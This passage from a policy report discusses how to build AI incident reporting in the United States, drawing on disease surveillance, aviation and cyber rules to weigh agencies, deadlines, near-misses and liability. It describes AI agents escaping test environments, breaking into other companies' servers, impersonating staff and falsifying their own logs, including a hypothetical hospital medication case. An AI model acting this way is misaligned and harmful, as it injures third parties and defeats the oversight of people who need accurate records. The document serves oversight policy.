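State and federal officials could supply several of the missing parts without waiting for Congress. They could agree on a list of events, a form and a time limit for the state's phone call, much as CSTE and the CDC do. Cal OES could do most of its required weighing of risks in advance for each type of event.

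The salmonella and toxic shock figures suggest that such a list should describe events that are easy to verify. "Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" resembles the toxic shock definition, because it depends on several judgements by someone who may not want to file. "An agent reached a computer outside its test environment" is closer to a positive laboratory result, because a company's logs can often show whether it happened.

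### A control incident reported in Sacramento

Suppose that on Monday 3 May 2027 a frontier developer discovers that one of its agents got out of a test environment and entered the servers of a company that runs medication cabinets for hospitals. The agent altered the cabinets' stock records, and a patient in Fresno received the wrong drug and became seriously ill. The developer shuts the agent down and believes the danger has passed, unaware that cabinets in Nevada, Texas and Ohio also hold altered records.

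This is a control incident under the federal guidance. It is very probably a critical safety incident too, because loss of control of a model injured someone. The developer must report to Cal OES in Sacramento by Tuesday 18 May, and files on the afternoon of Wednesday 5 May. For simplicity, this example follows only the California report.

Under the present rules, the duty officer at Cal OES reads a short statement about one hospital in California. The officer can call the hospital and ask the developer questions, but the developer does not have to answer. Whether anyone in Washington hears about the incident that week depends on the officer's judgement. Hospitals in the other three states may notice odd stock counts and blame their own staff.

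Under rules like those for disease, the officer would find "uninstructed agent, outside system, patient harmed" in the top tier of the agreed list that afternoon and phone a federal number by evening, before anyone had established exactly what the agent did. On Thursday Cal OES would send a standard record naming the model and version, the cabinet company and how the agent got in. Federal staff would ask the cabinet company for a list of its customers, find hospitals in four states and warn them all. They could also ask other developers whether their agents had reached the same servers.

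The four-hour call would not help if the developer had already taken its full 15 days to report. In the 2000s, North Carolina's reporting deadlines for doctors ranged from immediate to seven days, depending on the disease. An AI incident reporting system based on this model would need similarly tiered deadlines for companies as well as state offices.

The example also depends on a federal official answering the phone and taking charge. CISA, CAISI and the FBI could each do part of the work, but none is responsible for taking Cal OES's call and coordinating the rest.

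### How far does the comparison hold?

Disease surveillance shows that a federal system for receiving reports can work for decades without a federal requirement to report to it. States notify it voluntarily, but their notices depend on reports that doctors and laboratories are required to make. The system is evidence that states will voluntarily forward reports, but it offers little evidence about whether companies will voluntarily report on themselves, as the White House asked AI developers to do in October.

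The North Carolina figures also suggest that mandatory reports may be incomplete. A busy doctor may forget a form or not know the rule. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the rule, so it is more likely to miss a report because it doesn't notice the incident or reads the definition narrowly. OpenAI and Anthropic took days or months to notice incidents in 2026. A second source of reports would help with both problems. Outside testing firms are the nearest counterpart to laboratories in disease surveillance, since a firm like Irregular, which built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's breaches, may have its own records of what an agent did. Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people for this reason.

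Press coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a public database of self-driving car incidents, drawn from news stories, with the crash reports that California requires companies to file within ten days. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the mandatory reports recorded zero to 22. The two sources led to the same classification of how the risk was developing in about 15 percent of months, little better than the 10 percent expected by chance.

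Because there are few frontier developers, AI incident reporting serves a different purpose from routine disease surveillance. The CDC received more than 120,000 reports of salmonella infection in the three years that Jajosky and Groseclose studied, enough to reveal trends. California may receive only a handful of AI reports in a year, too few for useful statistics. That matters less for an emergency channel, since health officials respond to a single case of smallpox without waiting for a trend. With so few reports, a state could phone a federal agency about each one and skip the weekly reporting cycle that slowed the disease data.

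The source is also easier to find when there are few developers. After an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving operations at once. Abraham and colleagues contrast that case with deepfake tools that anonymous users had already copied thousands of times. A frontier developer that runs its own model resembles Uber because officials know whom to call, but a model whose weights anyone can download is much closer to the deepfake tools.

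Disease surveillance's approach to confidentiality is harder to copy for AI reports. The CDC can still use a measles record after a state removes the patient's name. Removing a developer's name from an AI report would hide little, because few companies could have built the model, and federal staff would need the name to get the model fixed. They might also need some of the developer's trade secrets.

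The CDC does not license or fine the doctors whose cases it counts, so they have little reason to hide a case from it. A developer whose report reached the Commerce Department, however, could face an export order like the one in June. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of a penalty discourages reports.

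Health departments also add information before they notify the CDC, by interviewing patients, tracing contacts and ordering tests. Neither Cal OES nor DFS is known to have a team that could examine a frontier model. An office without one would mostly add delay if it held a report until it had investigated. The rule for plague and botulism suits such an office better, since the state would pass on a suspected case at once and leave the classification to others.

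A voluntary link also depends on reasonably good relations between the states and Washington. After the federal government announced its exit from WHO, California, Illinois, New York State and New York City joined the organisation's outbreak network (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). Those three states are also the ones with AI incident-reporting laws, and the administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. The health agencies were in the habit of notifying the CDC long before this dispute, whereas state AI offices would have to start reporting to federal responders during it.

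The CDC's capacity to respond is the hardest part of disease surveillance to reproduce for AI incidents. A state epidemiologist who phones about a suspected case of smallpox has good reason to call, because the CDC can analyse samples, send help and alert health departments across the country. CAISI has no responders to send. Until some federal body can offer states similar help, a four-hour rule would mainly get their reports sooner to an agency that can't send anyone.

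## Should there be one mandatory federal recipient, and which body should it be?

Before choosing an agency to receive AI incident reports, Congress would have to decide what it wants the reports for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey 2026) makes this point about computer intrusions, where reporting rules have multiplied for years. It argues that governments cannot reconcile those rules until they know which decisions each report should inform, because those decisions determine how soon a report must arrive and what it must contain.

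Healey's figures come from a 2023 federal study that found 22 agencies with cyber reporting requirements, 13 separate forms and 10 websites. Only three agencies accepted another agency's form. The law firm Skadden's summary of the study, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), notes that deadlines under consumer protection and privacy rules ran from a week to two months. Some rules required a report only after a "serious impact", while others required one when harm was merely possible. Federal AI reporting is new enough for Congress to avoid the same fragmentation.

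### What would the government do with a report?

A report about a frontier AI incident could serve at least five purposes, which call for different facts at different speeds.

| Purpose | What the reader needs | How soon | Best-suited reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping victims | Who is affected and how the agent or intruder got in | Hours | CISA |
| Catching offenders | Account details and preserved logs | Hours to days | FBI |
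| Warning others | The method, without names | About a day | CISA for infrastructure operators, CAISI for AI developers |
| Learning | Model version, settings, tools and a full record of what happened | Weeks to months | CAISI or an independent board |
| Oversight | When the company knew, and what it has fixed | Weeks, with follow-up | A regulator that can compel answers |

The Hugging Face breach shows why a single form would struggle to do all this. On 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Hugging Face urgently needed to know which login details the agents had stolen. The FBI had a complaint about an unknown attacker and needed to know who it was. Other developers needed a warning to check their own tests. Anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour would have wanted the complete activity records, which took weeks to analyse. A 24-hour deadline for all of this information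 would have produced guesses, but a report that waited for the analysis would have reached Hugging Face far too late.

A short notice followed by a fuller account would solve the timing problem. It would not settle who should read each part.

### How do the candidates compare?

| Body | Independence | Technical skill | Power | Secrecy | Would companies speak freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Weak, with no statute of its own | Best in government on model behaviour | None | Good for joint research, uncertain otherwise | Perhaps, but it shares a department with the export-control bureau |
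| CISA | Moderate, inside Homeland Security | Strong on networks, limited on models | Subpoenas, once CIRCIA's rule takes effect | Strong for cyber reports | Fairly freely, since it does not prosecute |
| FBI | Moderate, inside the Justice Department | Strong on forensics | Warrants and subpoenas | Strong during an investigation | As victims, yes. As possible suspects, no |
| Intelligence or defence office | Weak, under the President's direct control | Strong on foreign hackers | Contract terms and influence over export controls | Strongest | Only companies on good terms with the administration |
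| New Commerce regulator | Depends on its statute | Would have to hire | Fines, inspections, perhaps emergency orders | Depends on its statute | Probably no more than the law required |
| Independent investigation board | Potentially the strongest | Would have to hire | Subpoenas but no penalties | Evidence confidential, findings public | Probably, once it had a record |

CAISI could work out why an agent misbehaved, while CISA could warn a hospital that the agent had reached its servers. Which ability matters more depends on what usually goes wrong. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures at the labs came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, CISA's specialists would recognise most incidents. But OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own activity logs, and few network specialists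 have dealt with software that does this without being told to.

Neither CISA nor CAISI has much spare capacity. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and Healey (2026) reports in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* that the agency is ending the free security assessments it offered to infrastructure operators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists conditions under which reporting systems work well, including enough staff to review the reports and existing authority for the agency to act early. CAISI has a budget of $10 million and no such authority.

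The FBI has the powers that CAISI lacks. Brett Leatherman, who runs its cyber division, thinks companies share too little because they misunderstand what the bureau does with their data. He says the FBI uses it to help victims as well as to investigate (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). That should reassure a developer whose weights a foreign government has stolen, but it is less reassuring when a developer's own agent broke into someone else's network, because the developer itself might be a suspect.

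An intelligence or defence office could compare a report of stolen weights with secret intelligence about the thieves, but it is a poor choice for most other incidents. The Pentagon buys AI models and has fought with Anthropic over how it may use them, so a company could have to report a failure to an unhappy customer. Classified handling could also delay warnings to hospitals and utilities, where few staff have security clearances.

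A new regulator in the Commerce Department could compel companies to report incidents and penalize those that don't, but the department also promotes American exports. Congress faced a similar conflict over nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

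An independent board would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department's agencies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper by Dixon and Frase from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a body of this kind. It would be expensive, since the transportation board has about 400 staff and spends about $140 million a year, 14 times CAISI's budget. A separate statute would not fully protect it from politics, since President Trump dismissed a member of the transportation board in 2025. The transportation board's major investigations usually take a year or more, so a similar AI board could explain a disaster but would rarely help stop one.

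### Should companies have to report?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in a May 2026 brief that information sharing, a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that requiring institutions to share information with authorities tends to make them share less, especially when they lack protection from liability.

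Companies sometimes publish their failures without a legal duty to do so. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to each side's certainty that the other would publish, but acknowledges that two reports are limited evidence. A company faces this pressure only when the victim knows what happened, and the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted in July had not noticed its models' intrusions.

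The forum says that information shared under its members' 2025 agreement has already improved their safety and security. However, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement works in practice, so outsiders cannot check this claim. xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the forum's list of members.

One ransomware case gave the FBI a rare measurement of how many cybercrime victims report when reporting is mostly voluntary. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement, even though the FBI could have given them a key to unlock their files. A company whose own model caused the damage has less reason to report than those victims did.

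A legal duty would not produce complete reporting either, as the North Carolina disease figures show. But if every developer had to report the same events, an honest one would stand out less. That would correct an unfairness Arnold and Llerena identify in the voluntary system, where companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

The forum accepts that law may compel incident reports and asks for precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds. The Chamber's warning concerns the exchange of threat information, which it distinguishes from reporting for analysis after an event. Both positions are compatible with a federal duty to report stolen weights or serious injuries. The two sides still disagree about how far the duty should extend beyond such events.

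### Would companies hide incidents from a government that can punish them?

The export-control order of June 2026 gave developers a specific reason to be careful about what they tell the federal government. An example with invented figures shows how a company might decide whether to report a serious jailbreak that nobody else knows about.

Suppose an export order would cost the company $50 million in lost sales, and its lawyers estimate a 20 percent chance of an order if it reports the jailbreak. Reporting then has an expected cost of $10 million. If it doesn't report the jailbreak, the lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that officials will find out, impose the order and add a $1 million fine. Not reporting has an expected cost of $5.1 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide the jailbreak.

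Congress could make hiding the jailbreak more expensive or reporting it less expensive. One pending bill would set a maximum fine of $2 million for each day of delay. At that rate, a company that stayed silent for a month would owe an extra $60 million if officials found out, which would raise the expected cost of hiding the jailbreak to $11 million, slightly more than the cost of reporting it. Alternatively, a rule against using a company's own report to punish it might reduce the chance of an order after a report to 5 percent, and the expected cost of reporting to $2.5 million.

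If auditors had access to company records and employees could safely speak out, they would be more likely to expose unreported incidents, which would make the reporting duty more effective without a larger fine.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation protects people who report, and has received more than 2 million reports since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, even if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the violation from someone else.

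Moran's reporting bill would give AI developers similar protection. They would still fear an export order, which the government would describe as containment rather than punishment. They might reasonably ask that no order last more than a few days without a hearing.

The comparison is also limited because individual pilots file most of NASA's reports, usually about mistakes they were involved in. The closest counterpart in AI would let a developer's engineers report directly, without waiting for the company's lawyers to approve a statement.

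### Do near-misses count?

The aviation programme grew out of a near-miss that one airline had shared little outside the company. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

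*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends making near-misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that existing rules missed the year's most instructive failures, which the public learned of from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves.

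The Frontier Model Forum would leave near-misses to voluntary channels. It argues that requiring too many reports might cause officials to overlook the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who proposes a similar division, with mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and voluntary reports for near-misses and operational failures.

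That division would have excluded most of the breaches of 2026 because they killed nobody. It also makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. If an agent breaks into a hospital's servers and alters patient records, the developer has as much to learn when a nurse notices in time as when a patient dies.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) defines incidents by the claims a developer makes about its model, not by a list of harms. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit a software flaw. A jailbreak that made the model do so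 would be reportable even if nobody used it for an attack.

Because the definition depends on each developer's own claims, it would stay relevant as models changed. But a developer that claimed little would have little to report, so an agency would need to be able to reject a weak case. Ortega's regime also covers only publicly released models, so it would exclude break-ins during internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

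A workable compromise would require developers to report a few kinds of near-misses that company logs can confirm, such as an agent crossing the boundary of its test environment. They could report everything else voluntarily to a body that cannot punish them.

### Secrecy, publicity and lawsuits

Companies want confidentiality partly to protect trade secrets, but it can also protect the public, because a published account of how an agent escaped could help someone cause another escape.

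On the other hand, outside scrutiny helped officials and the public understand the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics and staff at OpenAI and its competitors quickly identified which important facts were missing, such as how hard it had been to escape the test environment. GovAI wants regulators to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry, which is difficult if every finding stays confidential.

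Air crash investigators publish their findings but keep some of the evidence confidential. The National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full report later. The law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish the relevant parts of the transcript. An AI investigator could likewise publish what failed and how to fix it while withholding victims' names and the details of an attack.

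The dispute over lawsuits is harder to resolve. Hoefer has described how a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report as readily as a safety researcher could. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, rules that would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly. Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for companies that disclose near-misses.

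The argument for full accountability is that someone still has to pay for the damage. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists because of an attack it did nothing to provoke. If a report made the facts in it unusable in court, a company could protect itself by putting every embarrassing fact into the report. Aviation law gives narrower protection. It bars the transportation board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but families can still sue using maintenance records and other evidence. An AI law could likewise protect the report and leave the underlying logs available to victims. GovAI's suggestion to begin with a pilot is sensible, because nobody has yet measured how much more AI companies would disclose if protected.

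### One recipient or automatic copies?

Companies and the government both have reasons to want a single place to report. *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* (Ellis, 2021), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation before Congress passed CIRCIA, argued for one federal requirement, with incentives to report while the government could still help. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) argues that CIRCIA still falls short and proposes a broader duty to report to both the FBI and another body.

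A developer could file a report once with a single agency, and the government would share it with other agencies that need it. CIRCIA takes this approach and will require CISA to make reports available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. However, companies may be less candid if a copy goes to an agency that can punish them, so the kind of event should determine which agencies receive copies automatically. The FBI should receive reports of suspected crimes, and CAISI should receive technical accounts of model behaviour. BIS, which controls exports, does not need routine access to either.

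Ortega would instead give most of the work to one government agency. Developers would notify it within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and it would coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then demand extensive access to the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to adopt the fixes. The proposal combines features of federal regimes for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. It would eliminate the delay between learning of a danger and acting on it. But it would combine investigation and regulation, which are separate in aviation, so engineers would explain their mistakes to the same officials who could impose expensive changes on their company.

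GovAI focuses on what should happen after an incident is reported. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, because the voluntary inquiries into the OpenAI breach were limited in scope. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face could not do in July. Developers would have to submit plans for fixing failures, and regulators would check that they carried out the plans.

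A blueprint OpenAI published in June would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan points out that CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The companies being evaluated would also help develop the methods. Khan notes that with roughly five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than the private assessors OpenAI proposes.

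Khan also warns that the blueprint leaves "critical safety incident" undefined, and compares this with the long struggle to define a reportable incident under CIRCIA. Congress could avoid a repeat by listing a few reportable events in the statute, so that the reporting duty could start while officials worked out the harder cases.

Some members of Congress doubt that a new system is necessary. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they wanted new guardrails, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) also reports that some members suggested current law might be enough. The objection has some force because the FBI and the FTC already have considerable powers,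 but they cannot use them on an incident they have not heard about. In the testimony *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026), head of the Institute for Security and Technology's cybersecurity centre, called on Congress to "shore up our institutions".

The lack of a designated federal recipient also affects dealings with other governments. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face breach, an American company's attack on another company's systems. No American federal agency had a legal right to receive such a notice. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents in October, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot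 to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The United States could take part more easily if one agency represented it.

CISA is the existing body best suited to collect the reports. It already accepts both voluntary and mandatory reports, it works with the infrastructure operators who may need warnings, and it cannot fine developers or take their models offline. Congress would have to extend CIRCIA's confidentiality rules to cover control incidents that involve no intrusion, and fund more staff. CAISI should receive the technical accounts automatically and do most of the analysis. If Congress creates a Commerce regulator instead, the regulator will need the same links to CISA and the FBI, and a barrier between incident reports and export decisions.

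Whichever agency collects incident reports should accept them from people outside the frontier companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available AI models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Anyone can run such models on their own computers, so the developer may not know when one causes harm. The first useful report would probably come from a victim or a security researcher.
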